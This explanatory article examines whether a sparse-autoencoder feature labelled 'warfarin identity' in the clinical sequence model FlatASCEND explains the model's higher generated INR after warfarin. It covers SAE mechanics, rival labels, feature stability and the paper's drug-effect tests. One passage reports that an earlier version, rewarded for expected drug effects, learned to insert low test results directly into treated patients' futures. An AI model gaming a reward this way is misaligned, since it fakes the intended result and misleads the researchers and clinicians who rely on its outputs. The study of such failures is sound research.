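# Does an Interpretability Feature for Anticoagulant Use Explain the Clinical Association It Appears to Track?

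## A warfarin feature and the question it raises

FlatASCEND is an AI model that learned from hospital records to predict the next event in a patient's history. Its internal state can be rewritten as a sum of simpler parts by a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that here has 3,072 units. One of these units, feature 60, becomes active mainly where the record contains the anticoagulant warfarin. In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) labelled it "warfarin identity". Separately, they found that the model generates higher values of the international normalised ratio (INR), a blood test of clotting time, after a warfarin entry than after a comparator entry.

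The model contains a warfarin feature and predicts higher INR after warfarin. The feature may raise the prediction, but these two findings do not establish that it does, because neither shows what the model does with the feature once it is active.

The gap is common in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs from its internal states. It is easy to find a unit whose activity rises and falls with a concept, but harder to show that the network's output depends on that unit. The question here is about the model's computation, since warfarin is already known to raise INR in patients.

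### Warfarin and the INR

Warfarin is a tablet that doctors prescribe to prevent and treat blood clots, for example in people with an irregular heart rhythm or a mechanical heart valve. Four of the proteins that make blood clot (factors II, VII, IX and X) do not work until an enzyme modifies them, in a reaction that converts vitamin K from its active form to an inactive one. A second enzyme restores the active form so that the body can reuse the vitamin. Warfarin blocks this second step, as *Back to basics*, a 2024 review of the coagulation pathway, explains. Active vitamin K then runs low, and the liver makes fewer working clotting factors.

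Warfarin takes days to work because the clotting factors already in the blood keep working until the body clears them. According to the warfarin chapter of StatPearls, an online medical reference, a patient's INR may start to rise 36 to 72 hours after the first dose, and the drug reaches its peak effect after five to seven days.

The INR starts from a simpler measurement, the prothrombin time. A laboratory adds calcium and a clotting reagent to the patient's plasma and counts the seconds until a clot forms. Reagents differ in sensitivity, however, so the same blood can give different times in two laboratories. The World Health Organization introduced the INR in 1983 to correct for this. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process*, give the formula:

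INR = (PT / MNPT)^ISI

Here PT is the patient's prothrombin time, MNPT is the mean normal prothrombin time, and ISI is the reagent's international sensitivity index. If the mean normal time is 12 seconds and the patient's time is 24, the INR is 2 with an ISI of 1 and about 2.3 with an ISI of 1.2. A healthy person who takes no anticoagulant has an INR of about 1. Most patients on warfarin have a target between 2 and 3, but *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 55–65% of patients stay in the safe range under regular care.

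A high INR can have causes other than warfarin, and StatPearls' *International Normalized Ratio* lists liver disease, vitamin K deficiency and several other anticoagulants among them. Warfarin also changes how often doctors order the test, whatever the result. StatPearls advises daily INR measurements for hospital patients who are starting the drug. Warfarin and INR entries therefore appear close together in hospital records partly because of the drug's biological effect and partly because of routine monitoring, and a model trained on those records can learn the association from either.

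### How FlatASCEND turns a record into a prediction

FlatASCEND is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It has 14.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes it tiny by current standards. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. FlatASCEND processes a medical record as a sequence of tokens too, with one for each clinical event. When a patient receives warfarin, the record gains the token MED:ANTICOAGULANT:WARFARIN. The authors sorted the results of each laboratory test into quintiles, or fifths, so an INR result becomes one of five tokens, from LAB:INR:Q1 for the lowest fifth to LAB:INR:Q5 for the highest. The token does not include the INR value itself, so two patients with quite different high readings can end up with the same one.

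Feature 60 comes from a version of the model trained on MIMIC-IV, a research database with about 425,000 admissions to a single hospital. This version's vocabulary has 239 tokens, including one for each of 33 individual drugs. Another version has a 220-token vocabulary that groups those drugs into classes.

Take a short stretch of an invented record:

LAB:INR:Q2 → MED:ANTICOAGULANT:WARFARIN → LAB:CREATININE:Q3 → ?

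The model has to predict the event at the question mark. It first looks up a vector, a list of 384 numbers, for each token. The vector for a laboratory token is the sum of two parts, one for the test and one for the quintile, so LAB:INR:Q2 and LAB:INR:Q5 share the INR part. The model then adds another vector that encodes the time since the previous event.

Each position in the record now has its own vector of 384 numbers, which passes through eight layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum of the original token vector and the layers' additions the "residual stream". Each layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

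Each layer of FlatASCEND has 12 attention heads and a feed-forward network. The attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, with a fixed penalty that reduces the weight of distant events. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. The feed-forward network works on each position separately.

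The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last position, which in the invented record belongs to the creatinine result. That vector initially contains no information about warfarin. The warfarin entry can raise the predicted INR only if an attention head moves information about it to the creatinine position.

After the eighth layer, the model compares the final vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable that token is as the next event. Anything that moves the final vector towards the vector for LAB:INR:Q5 therefore makes a very high INR more likely, other things being equal. A separate output predicts the time until the next event. Simulating a patient's future means drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it to the record and running the model again, many times over. The warfarin–INR association is a pattern in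 these simulated futures.

Feature 60 describes the residual stream at layer 6, and two more layers follow. By layer 6, attention in the earlier layers may have copied information about warfarin to later positions, and the last two layers can copy more. Information from a warfarin token can therefore reach an INR prediction by several routes, and the architecture does not require all of them to pass through a single feature at a single layer.

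### How the sparse autoencoder defines a feature

There is little reason to expect that interpreting the 384 numbers one at a time would work. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space of vectors and adjusting the layers' weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single coordinate has a special status. Networks also tend to store more concepts than they have coordinates, by spreading each concept over many numbers and letting the concepts overlap. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes this overlap, called superposition, for medical readers.

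A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions instead, meaning particular combinations of the 384 numbers. FlatASCEND's authors ran patient records through the model, collected the vectors at layer 6, and trained an SAE to rebuild each vector from a handful of ingredients. The SAE has two steps. The encoder works out which ingredients are present, and how strongly:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

- h is the vector from the residual stream, with 384 numbers.
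- W_enc is a matrix with 3,072 rows and 384 columns. Each row produces a score for one feature.
- b_enc is a list of 3,072 offsets, one per feature.
- TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. In this SAE, K is 16.
- z is the resulting list of 3,072 activations, of which no more than 16 differ from zero.

The decoder then adds the ingredients up again:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

- W_dec is a matrix with 384 rows and 3,072 columns. Each column is the direction of one feature, scaled to a length of 1.
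- b_dec is a list of 384 offsets.
- ĥ is the reconstruction of h.

A feature consists of an activation and a direction. At each position, Feature 60 contributes its activation multiplied by its column of W_dec to the reconstruction.

An example with two numbers and two features shows the whole procedure. Suppose that h = (2, 2), all the offsets are zero, and K is 1. Feature A has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and Feature B the direction (−0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses these same numbers as its rows. The score for A is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, and the score for B is −0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. TopK keeps the larger score, so z = (2.8, 0). The decoder multiplies A's direction by 2.8 and returns ĥ = (2.24, 1.68). The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is (−0.24, 0.32), which is exactly the part of h that belonged to Feature B. If A were a "warfarin" feature, detecting it would require both numbers in h.

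In the toy case, both directions can be at right angles because the space has two dimensions. FlatASCEND's SAE has 3,072 directions in a 384-dimensional space, so they cannot all be at right angles. Its features must overlap to some degree, and a change along one direction will usually shift the encoder's scores for others.

Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of offsets to minimize the squared distance between h and ĥ. At layer 6 of the MIMIC-IV model, the reconstruction captures about 90% of the variance in the vectors. FlatASCEND may well use some of the information in the remaining 10%.

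This training target rewards the SAE only for rebuilding the internal state, regardless of the model's predictions. Metzger and colleagues describe newer SAEs whose training takes account of the model's output, but FlatASCEND's is not one of them. If warfarin shifts the state at layer 6 in a recognisable way, training favours a feature such as Feature 60 that represents the shift, whether or not the last two layers use that shift.

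The SAE is also separate from FlatASCEND, which makes its predictions without it. The name "warfarin identity" came last, from people who looked at the tokens on which the feature was active. Such names involve judgement. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on chest pain, the ST segment of a heart tracing and the blood marker troponin, which one physician might label "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina".

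### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that Feature 60 explains why FlatASCEND predicts higher INR after warfarin is making three claims at once:

- Feature 60 responds to warfarin. Its activation is high at warfarin tokens and mostly absent elsewhere.
- Feature 60 affects INR predictions. If one changes its activation and leaves the patient's record alone, the probabilities of the INR tokens change.
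- Feature 60 carries the warfarin–INR association. A warfarin token raises the generated INR at least partly because it activates Feature 60, and that activation in turn raises the prediction.

Researchers can check whether the feature responds to warfarin by observation alone, running many records through the model and counting the tokens on which the feature is active. To find out whether it affects INR predictions, they have to intervene, for instance by setting its activation to zero and running the model again. Even a feature that responded perfectly to warfarin would have no effect on these predictions if the last two layers didn't use its direction.

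A feature could affect INR predictions without carrying the association. Suppose the model generates an average INR quintile of 3.6 after warfarin and 3.5 after the comparator, a gap of 0.1. If switching a feature off lowers the averages to 3.4 and 3.3, the feature affects INR predictions but explains none of the gap, which is still 0.1. If both averages were 3.5 instead, the gap would have closed, and the evidence that the feature carries the association would be much stronger. The first result is a real possibility for Feature 60, because it is also active on some tokens other than warfarin, including INR results, and so could be active in both arms of the comparison.

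Metzger and colleagues regard SAE features as a source of hypotheses about a model and a means of auditing it after the fact. Feature 60 supplies a good hypothesis, which is that the feature plays a part in the warfarin–INR association. FlatASCEND considers this plausible and treats it as a hypothesis. It also reports experiments that suppressed features of the model and measured the association again. It concludes that this analysis "did not establish a direct causal link" between Feature 60 and the association.

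## What the feature responds to

The evidence for naming Feature 60 "warfarin identity" is one short entry in a supplement. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* that 84% of the feature's activations fall on its most frequent token, MED:ANTICOAGULANT:WARFARIN. They call this share the top-1 fraction. The other 16% fall on related tokens, including other anticoagulants and INR measurements. The authors take this as a sign that the feature "encodes warfarin use as a clinical concept".

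The 84% figure is high for layer 6. Another feature in the same dictionary, which the authors connect with high troponin, has only 30% of its activations on its top token. In SAEs they trained on a version of the model for INSPECT, a dataset of Stanford outpatients, the average layer-6 feature was active on about 30 different tokens. Feature 60 is much closer to a single-token detector. It is not typical, though, because the authors chose their case studies from features whose activations were concentrated in one clinical category.

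### What the 84% measures

The top-1 fraction is the probability that the current token is warfarin, given that the feature is active. A reader who hears of a "warfarin feature" will probably assume the reverse as well, that the feature is active whenever warfarin appears. That is a different probability, and the two can be far apart. Here are invented counts for two features with the same top-1 fraction:

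| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on warfarin tokens | 840 | 840 |
| Activations on other tokens | 160 | 160 |
| Warfarin tokens in the records | 900 | 8,400 |
| Share of activations that fall on warfarin | 84% | 84% |
| Share of warfarin tokens that activate the feature | 93% | 10% |

Feature A misses 60 warfarin tokens. Feature B misses nine out of ten warfarin tokens, so an account of how the model handles warfarin based on Feature B would omit most cases. Sainsbury and colleagues report the share of Feature 60's activations that occur on warfarin tokens, but not the share of warfarin tokens that activate it, so Feature 60 could resemble either.

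Gaps of this size do occur in clinical models. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) catalogued the SAE features of a small transformer they had trained on the diagnoses of 502,383 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. One feature has 98.6% of its activation on the code for reflux disease, which makes it look even purer than Feature 60, but it is active at only 31.0% of reflux events. It responds to reflux in patients who also have gastritis or duodenitis on record.

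Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) call the reverse probability "sensitivity" in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. To measure it for features in language models, they gave a language model passages that activated a feature, had it write similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored well on interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of one half or less. Most features did better than that, and Feature 60 may too. This would be easy to check without generating new examples, because warfarin has its own token in FlatASCEND and one could count how often the feature activates on it.

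The SAE's design can distort such counts in both directions, because TopK keeps only the 16 highest-scoring features at each token. In a complicated patient's record, 16 other features might outscore Feature 60 at a warfarin token, so its activation would be zero even though its score was positive. At an uneventful INR token where few other features score highly, Feature 60 might be kept with a very small score. The top-1 fraction is a share of activations, so it counts weak and strong ones equally. Antal and colleagues instead add up the activation strengths and call the total activation mass. If Feature 60 is only faintly active on INR tokens, warfarin's share of its activation mass is higher than 84%.

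### Correlated tokens in hospital records

Other anticoagulants and INR results are related to warfarin pharmacologically, but they also appear next to it in the record because starting a patient on warfarin follows a routine. *Follow-up and management of valvular heart disease patients with prosthetic valve*, a guideline for Indian practice, recommends starting with heparin, a fast-acting anticoagulant, and measuring a baseline INR. The patient then starts warfarin or a similar drug, has an INR check on the morning of the second day, and stops heparin once the INR is in the therapeutic range. *Measurement of non-VKA oral anticoagulants versus classic ones* recommends continuing daily INR checks in hospital until the result has been in range for at least two consecutive days. Stable patients at home can be checked every 4 to 12 weeks.

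A hospital stay that includes a first dose of warfarin is therefore likely to produce something like this (invented) sequence, with heparin and several INR results in a short stretch:

LAB:INR:Q1 → heparin → warfarin → LAB:INR:Q1 → warfarin → LAB:INR:Q3

Sainsbury and colleagues found that in MIMIC-IV records, a laboratory token of some kind follows a medication token within five positions 83% of the time. Almost any feature that responds to a drug will therefore activate near laboratory results.

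Warfarin use also correlates with the conditions it is prescribed for, such as atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), and with the other tests and drugs that patients with those conditions receive. These correlations cause confounding by indication in estimates of the drug's effect. They also mean that a feature could respond to the kind of patient who receives warfarin even if most of its activations are on the warfarin token.

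### Rival labels and the cases that would separate them

A feature's label is a hypothesis about when the feature will be active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for such labels. It rates a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is selected examples that activate the feature. The support is stronger if the label also passes tests on "hard negatives", which resemble the activating examples but should leave the feature inactive. Feature 60's percentages are stronger evidence than a few selected examples, but they include no hard negatives.

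At least five labels fit an 84% share on warfarin and 16% on related tokens:

- **The warfarin token.** The feature detects this one token wherever it occurs, and the other activations are incidental.
- **Warfarin use.** The feature is active while the patient is on warfarin, including at some later events. This is the authors' reading.
- **Anticoagulant use.** The feature responds to blood-thinning treatment in general, of which warfarin happens to be the most frequent example.
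- **INR monitoring.** The feature responds to a course of repeated INR checks, which warfarin usually sets off.
- **A patient type.** The feature responds to signs of, say, atrial fibrillation.

The table shows where each label implies that the feature should be active.

| Label | Heparin without warfarin | Apixaban without warfarin | High INR from liver disease | Warfarin before any INR test | INR result the day after warfarin |
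|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin token | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Warfarin use | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anticoagulant use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR monitoring | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atrial fibrillation | Only in patients who have it | Only in patients who have it | Only in patients who have it | Only in patients who have it | Only in patients who have it |

The obvious way to test the anticoagulant label is to see whether the feature responds to heparin in patients who are not about to start warfarin. Apixaban, a direct oral anticoagulant, blocks one clotting factor directly and needs no routine INR checks. Doctors prescribe it for atrial fibrillation, as they do warfarin, so it would test the feature on a different token in similar patients treated for a similar purpose. However, apixaban may be too rare in these records. Sainsbury and colleagues had to drop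 a comparison between apixaban and warfarin because too few patients had received apixaban.

Liver disease can raise the INR without any drug, so it separates INR monitoring from the three drug labels. Patients can also take warfarin without having an INR test. *Characteristics of patients with thromboembolic disorders on warfarin therapy* reports that hospital patients had a median of three INR tests, but five had none during their stay. Some were already taking warfarin when they arrived, and others did not stay long.

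None of these four cases can show whether the feature responds to the warfarin token or to warfarin use. That requires the last column, an event after the dose. Testing the patient-type label also requires comparing people who take warfarin for atrial fibrillation with people who take it for a mechanical valve. Diagnosis tokens make up only 1.5% of the MIMIC-IV sequences, so researchers would do better to take the diagnosis from the original hospital record. The model could still infer the patient type from other drugs and tests.

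Where real cases are scarce, researchers can create them by editing records. They could replace the warfarin token with heparin, leave every earlier event unchanged and run the model again. Any change in Feature 60's activation at that position must then come from the token. Antal and colleagues made this kind of edit to test a feature that seemed to respond to appendicitis in younger people. When they moved the diagnosis to age 60, the feature switched off in all 51 edited records. When they moved older patients' appendicitis to age 20, it switched on in 96.1% of 128 records.

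Inserting an earlier gastritis diagnosis switched the reflux feature on in 98.4% of 128 records. Only 42 of those 128 records contained an earlier gastritis entry to delete, and deleting it switched the feature off in about 41 of them. The overall activation rate therefore fell only from 100% to 68.0%.

Edited records, however, may not resemble any real patient. Replacing warfarin with apixaban in a record with a rising INR and daily INR checks would create an odd combination, and the model might respond to that oddity. Using both real contrasting cases and edited ones is therefore worthwhile.

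### How to read the other 16%

The authors' reading has some support. A feature that only detected the warfarin token should not be active on an INR result. Attention can carry information about warfarin to later positions, so the vector at an INR token may well encode that the patient is on the drug. A feature that responded to this information would be correctly named "warfarin use".

However, heparin and INR results are tokens that would appear near warfarin because of hospital routine, so a feature that responded to anything near warfarin would have the same list of related tokens. The 16% is therefore evidence that Feature 60 is not a perfect token detector, but poor evidence that it represents a clinical concept.

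An INR token could activate a warfarin feature in two other ways. FlatASCEND may already be predicting a dose of warfarin as the next event at that token, in which case Feature 60 would register an expected prescription. The SAE could also have merged two signals. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an SAE with too few features tends to mix correlated ones, because its training objective favours reconstructing several features imperfectly over reconstructing one perfectly. This SAE may have too few features even with 3,072 for 239 tokens, because the state at layer 6 also encodes combinations of tokens, and there are far more of those.

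The order of events would help separate these explanations. If Feature 60 is active on INR results that come after warfarin but not on others, the authors' reading is much better supported. If it is active on INR results just before the first dose, it probably reflects an expected prescription. If it is active on INR results whether or not the patient ever takes warfarin, it responds to INR itself.

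Counting how many of Feature 60's INR activations follow a warfarin dose requires a baseline, because many INR results follow one anyway. If 30% of all INR results in the records follow a dose and 32% of the feature's INR activations do too, co-occurrence explains the activations. If 95% of the activations follow a dose, the feature is picking out patients on warfarin.

*TRAIL-UKB* turns this comparison into a general method. For each feature, Antal and colleagues calculate how often some context should accompany its activations if the feature responded only to the tokens themselves:

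Q(b) = Σ_t π_t B_t(b)

- b is the context, for example a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation.
- π_t is the share of the feature's activation mass that falls on token t.
- B_t(b) is how often context b accompanies token t across all the records.
- Q(b) is the expected frequency of the context, summed over all tokens.

In an invented example, 84% of Feature 60's activation mass falls on warfarin, 10% on INR results and 6% on heparin, and atrial fibrillation accompanies 40%, 30% and 20% of these tokens, respectively. The expected frequency of atrial fibrillation, based on this token mix alone, is 0.84 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.378. An observed frequency of 38% would mean that the feature has no special connection with atrial fibrillation, even if only 10% of all patients had the condition. An observed frequency of 70% would favour the patient-type label.

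In UK Biobank, 99.6% of the reflux feature's activation mass occurred where the patient's history included gastritis or duodenitis, against an expected 31.2%. Most of the 2,037 features that looked like single-event detectors showed much weaker links to context. Only 17.5% passed the study's threshold for an unusual link with other diagnoses, and 12.2% passed its threshold for unusual timing or demographics. If Feature 60 is like them, it is more likely to be a plain token detector than a subtle clinical concept.

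*TRAIL-UKB* also shows that a feature can respond to record-keeping but appear to track a disease. One feature was active mostly on diagnoses dated July 1, a pattern that could be mistaken for a seasonal illness. Self-reported diagnoses accounted for 98.6% of its activation mass, and July 1 was probably the default date for events whose exact day was unknown. When the researchers moved these events to June 15, the feature stopped activating. Similarly, an "INR monitoring" feature would respond to what hospitals do when patients take warfarin, not to the drug itself.

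The method would need changes for FlatASCEND. The UK Biobank model uses events both before and after each point in a patient's history, whereas FlatASCEND uses only earlier events, so the baseline should count only earlier context. UK Biobank also lists each diagnosis once, while hospital records repeat warfarin and INR tokens day after day, so a few patients with long stays could supply a large part of Feature 60's activations.

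### Feature splitting and absorption

Even a well-tested label describes only one feature, and the SAE may represent warfarin with several. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe two ways this happens. In one, feature splitting, a concept that has a single feature in a small dictionary gets several narrower ones in a larger one, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". *Glyph* (2026), which applies SAEs to clinical images, reports and laboratory data, notes that standard TopK SAEs tend to produce fine-grained features and underrepresent broader concepts. FlatASCEND's SAE is also a standard TopK SAE, so it could have one feature for a first dose of warfarin and another for long-term treatment. Feature 60 would then be only part of the model's representation of the drug.

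Broad anticoagulant features exist in other models. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists one in Google's language model Gemma 2 27B with the automatic label "anticoagulant activity and medications". FlatASCEND may have a similar broad feature, but Feature 60's statistics can't show whether it does.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in a smaller Gemma model that was active on words beginning with S and looked quite reliable, but it stayed inactive on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" supplied that information instead, because its direction included a component for "starts with S". That component was about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so the component contributed a similar amount.

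The SAE benefits from this arrangement because it can represent "short" with one active feature instead of two. FlatASCEND's SAE would also benefit from using fewer features, since it allows only 16 active features per position. At a warfarin token, it could use a general anticoagulant feature plus a warfarin feature, or it could represent both with Feature 60 and leave room for another feature. In the second case, the general feature would be inactive on warfarin, even though warfarin is an anticoagulant. Concluding from this that the model doesn't treat warfarin as an anticoagulant would be the kind of inference Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against, from an inactive feature to missing information.

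A more specific feature could also absorb some of Feature 60's cases. If the SAE had a feature for warfarin after valve surgery, for example, that feature might respond to the drug in those patients and leave Feature 60 inactive. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active features per token tend to learn features that are usually right when active but miss many relevant cases. We would expect such an SAE to produce features like Feature B, which has a high top-1 fraction but low sensitivity. However, their evidence comes from language models, and a limit of 16 active features per token may be less restrictive with a vocabulary of only 239 tokens.

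### Would another training run find Feature 60?

An SAE starts from random numbers, so training with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary for the same model. Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs with three seeds and paired their features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. At layer 6, 21% of the features had a match of at least 0.7 in the other runs. This threshold is lenient, since two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. Sainsbury and colleagues advise readers to treat individual features as "illustrative rather than stable".

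The 21% comes from the INSPECT model, while Feature 60 belongs to the MIMIC-IV dictionary. The INSPECT vocabulary groups drugs into classes and has no warfarin token, so that comparison could not have included a direct counterpart of Feature 60. The figure is a reason for caution about the authors' SAEs in general, but it does not mean that Feature 60 has a 21% chance of reappearing.

Feature 60's chance of recurring may be higher than 21%. In the same experiment, 42% of the features at layer 0 had a match, which the authors attribute to their being close to token detectors, as Feature 60 seems to be. Antal and colleagues found a similar pattern in UK Biobank, where 53% of all features and 77% of single-event detectors recurred in at least two of three training runs. Their matching rule also depended on when the features were active, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the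 21%. The direct test is to retrain the MIMIC-IV SAE with new seeds and look for a feature with a similar direction and activations.

If no such feature appeared, the model might still represent warfarin consistently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in nearly every run and about a tenth in almost none. The unstable features lay close to a subspace, a limited set of dimensions within the whole space. This subspace was much the same in every run, but the runs divided it into features differently.

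A test with artificial data shows how SAEs can learn different features from one training run to the next. The researchers built vectors from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of those features to a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. But a feature they learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well.

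The same could be true of warfarin, heparin and INR monitoring. If FlatASCEND represents them in a small shared subspace, one run might produce a feature that is mostly warfarin with some INR, and another might produce one for oral anticoagulants in general. Feature 60's division into 84% and 16% would then depend partly on the seed, and it would be better to study the subspace. For similar reasons, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way, and Feature 60 may be stable.

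A convincing label doesn't replace the retraining test. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features could still score well on automatic tests of interpretability, but few reappeared from one training run to the next.

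## Which association needs explaining

Suppose that Feature 60 reappears in every training run and that its label is right. It might then help to explain why warfarin goes together with a high INR, but that could mean any of three things:

- **The effect in patients.** The INR of a person who takes warfarin rises.
- **The association in hospital records.** INR results that follow a warfarin entry differ on average from other INR results. The drug's effect contributes to this difference, and so do doctors' decisions about whom to treat and when to test.
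- **The association in generated futures.** FlatASCEND generates higher INR results after a warfarin token than after a comparator token.

Feature 60 can directly explain only the pattern in generated futures. It describes the model's internal state, so removing it can change what the model generates but not patients' blood or existing hospital records.

The three can easily differ. Levine, Albers and Hripcsak (2018), in *Methodological variations in lagged regression for detecting physiologic drug effects*, tried to recover the expected effects of seven drugs, including warfarin, on four blood tests from the records of a New York hospital. They compared 64 versions of one regression. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version scored 0.705 against an expert's list of expected effects, and a large group of versions averaged close to 0.5. Even mundane choices affected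 the results, such as whether to measure time in days or in number of events. INR was not among the four tests, but there is no reason to assume that this kind of analysis would recover warfarin's effect on it accurately.

Generated futures can also diverge from the records. Sainsbury and colleagues further trained an earlier version of FlatASCEND, built on a diabetes registry, by rewarding it for generating the expected drug effects. Before this training, the model got the direction of the effect right in all three drug comparisons. Afterwards, with the same drugs and registry, it got none right, because it had learned the shortcut of inserting low test results directly into treated patients' futures.

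### How the incident-user test works

An incident user is someone who is just starting a drug. A patient who has taken warfarin for months already has an INR that reflects it, so Sainsbury and colleagues built their main test around the first dose. For each patient they took these steps:

1. Find the first entry for the drug and cut the record just before it.
2. Average the quintiles of the last five INR results before the cut. This is the baseline.
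3. Make two copies of the shortened record. Add the drug token to one and the comparator token to the other.
4. Generate 200 futures from each copy, and block all drugs of the same class while doing so. Otherwise a patient in the comparator arm might receive warfarin a few events later.
5. Average the generated INR quintiles in each arm and subtract the baseline.
6. Subtract the comparator arm's change from the warfarin arm's change. The result is the patient's difference-in-differences (DiD).

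Suppose a patient's last five INR results were in quintiles 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2, which gives a baseline of 1.6. To keep the arithmetic short, each arm has four futures, each with one INR result.

| | Warfarin arm | Comparator arm |
|---|---|---|
| Generated INR quintiles | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 2 |
| Average | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Baseline | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Change from baseline | +0.90 | +0.65 |

The DiD is 0.90 − 0.65 = +0.25. Most of the rise in the warfarin arm also happens in the comparator arm, so the warfarin arm alone would greatly exaggerate the association.

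The baseline turns out to make no difference. If T is the average in the warfarin arm, C the average in the comparator arm and B the baseline, then

DiD = (T − B) − (C − B) = T − C

In an ordinary difference-in-differences study, the treated and untreated groups are different people with different starting points, so it is very important to subtract each group's baseline. Here both arms start from the same record. Sainsbury and colleagues credit the within-patient subtraction with controlling for earlier INR levels, but the shared record already controls for them.

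Each patient contributes one DiD. The paper reports the average and applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the patients' differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. Treating all 200 futures as separate observations would make the evidence look far stronger than it is, since they are repeated draws from one model for one patient.

The blocking rule is one of two design details that affect what the warfarin result means. Doctors give warfarin daily, often with heparin at first. If the rule covers the whole drug class, the simulated patient gets one dose of warfarin and no heparin after it. Few real records look like that. Sainsbury and colleagues acknowledge that blocking can make one arm less plausible than the other.

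The paper names spironolactone as the comparator for the diuretic furosemide but doesn't name one for warfarin. If warfarin's comparator was heparin, a feature that responded to anticoagulants in general would be active in both arms and could hardly account for the gap between them. If it was an unrelated drug, the same feature could account for the whole gap.

### What the test found

Sainsbury and colleagues ran ten comparisons on MIMIC-IV, with 500 patients in each except the one on steroids in sepsis, which had 443. They report effects on blood tests in quintiles and effects on death as differences in the mortality rate.

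| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Authors' classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin → INR | +0.052 | 0.038 to 0.066 | Drug mechanism |
| Steroid → glucose | +0.119 | 0.104 to 0.133 | Drug mechanism |
| Furosemide vs spironolactone → potassium | −0.061 | −0.071 to −0.050 | Drug mechanism |
| Diuretic → potassium | −0.040 | −0.050 to −0.030 | Drug mechanism |
| Vasopressor → death | +0.069 | 0.062 to 0.076 | Prescribing pattern |
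| Statin in sepsis → death | −0.004 | −0.005 to −0.002 | Prescribing pattern |
| Insulin → glucose | +0.104 | 0.092 to 0.117 | Wrong |
| Anticoagulant → INR | −0.011 | −0.029 to 0.007 | Wrong |
| Steroid in sepsis → death | +0.014 | 0.011 to 0.018 | Wrong |
| Statin → glucose | +0.012 | 0.005 to 0.020 | Wrong (no effect expected) |

The paper counts six of the ten as correct, but it doesn't apply one standard throughout. The model generates more deaths after vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure in critically ill patients. The paper scores this as correct because sicker patients receive these drugs. The insulin result has the same kind of explanation, yet the paper scores it as wrong. By the stricter standard of matching what the drug itself does, four of the ten are correct.

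The association a feature would have to explain is small. Warfarin's +0.052 is about a twentieth of a quintile, which is how much the average would rise if one generated INR result in 19 moved up one quintile and the rest stayed where they were. We can't convert it into INR units without knowing the quintile boundaries.

The confidence interval is well clear of zero, so the model responds fairly consistently to the warfarin token, but that doesn't mean the response is pharmacologically correct. Insulin's shift is twice as large, has an equally narrow interval and is in the wrong direction. Even the statin comparison, included to show what happens when a drug has no effect, produced a shift nearly a quarter the size of warfarin's. An error of 0.05 quintiles would be unsurprising for this model.

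There is some broader evidence that the model has learned about drugs. Sainsbury and colleagues found the expected direction in 20 of 26 partly overlapping comparisons on MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. But many of the individual effects were close to zero, and the overall result doesn't establish that any particular one is correct.

### Warfarin is not the same as anticoagulants

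For INR, the association to be explained depends on whether the label is "warfarin" or "anticoagulant". The generated INR is 0.052 quintiles higher after a warfarin token. After a general anticoagulant token, it is 0.011 quintiles lower, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no difference.

Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the weak class result to the mixture of drugs in the class. Hospital routine could also contribute, because patients who start warfarin stop heparin once their INR is in range, so heparin entries will tend to cluster while the INR is still low. If a quarter of anticoagulant entries were warfarin, with a shift of +0.052, and the rest were drugs with a shift of −0.032, the class average would be −0.011. The proportions are invented, but they show how a real association for one drug can vanish when a single token stands for several.

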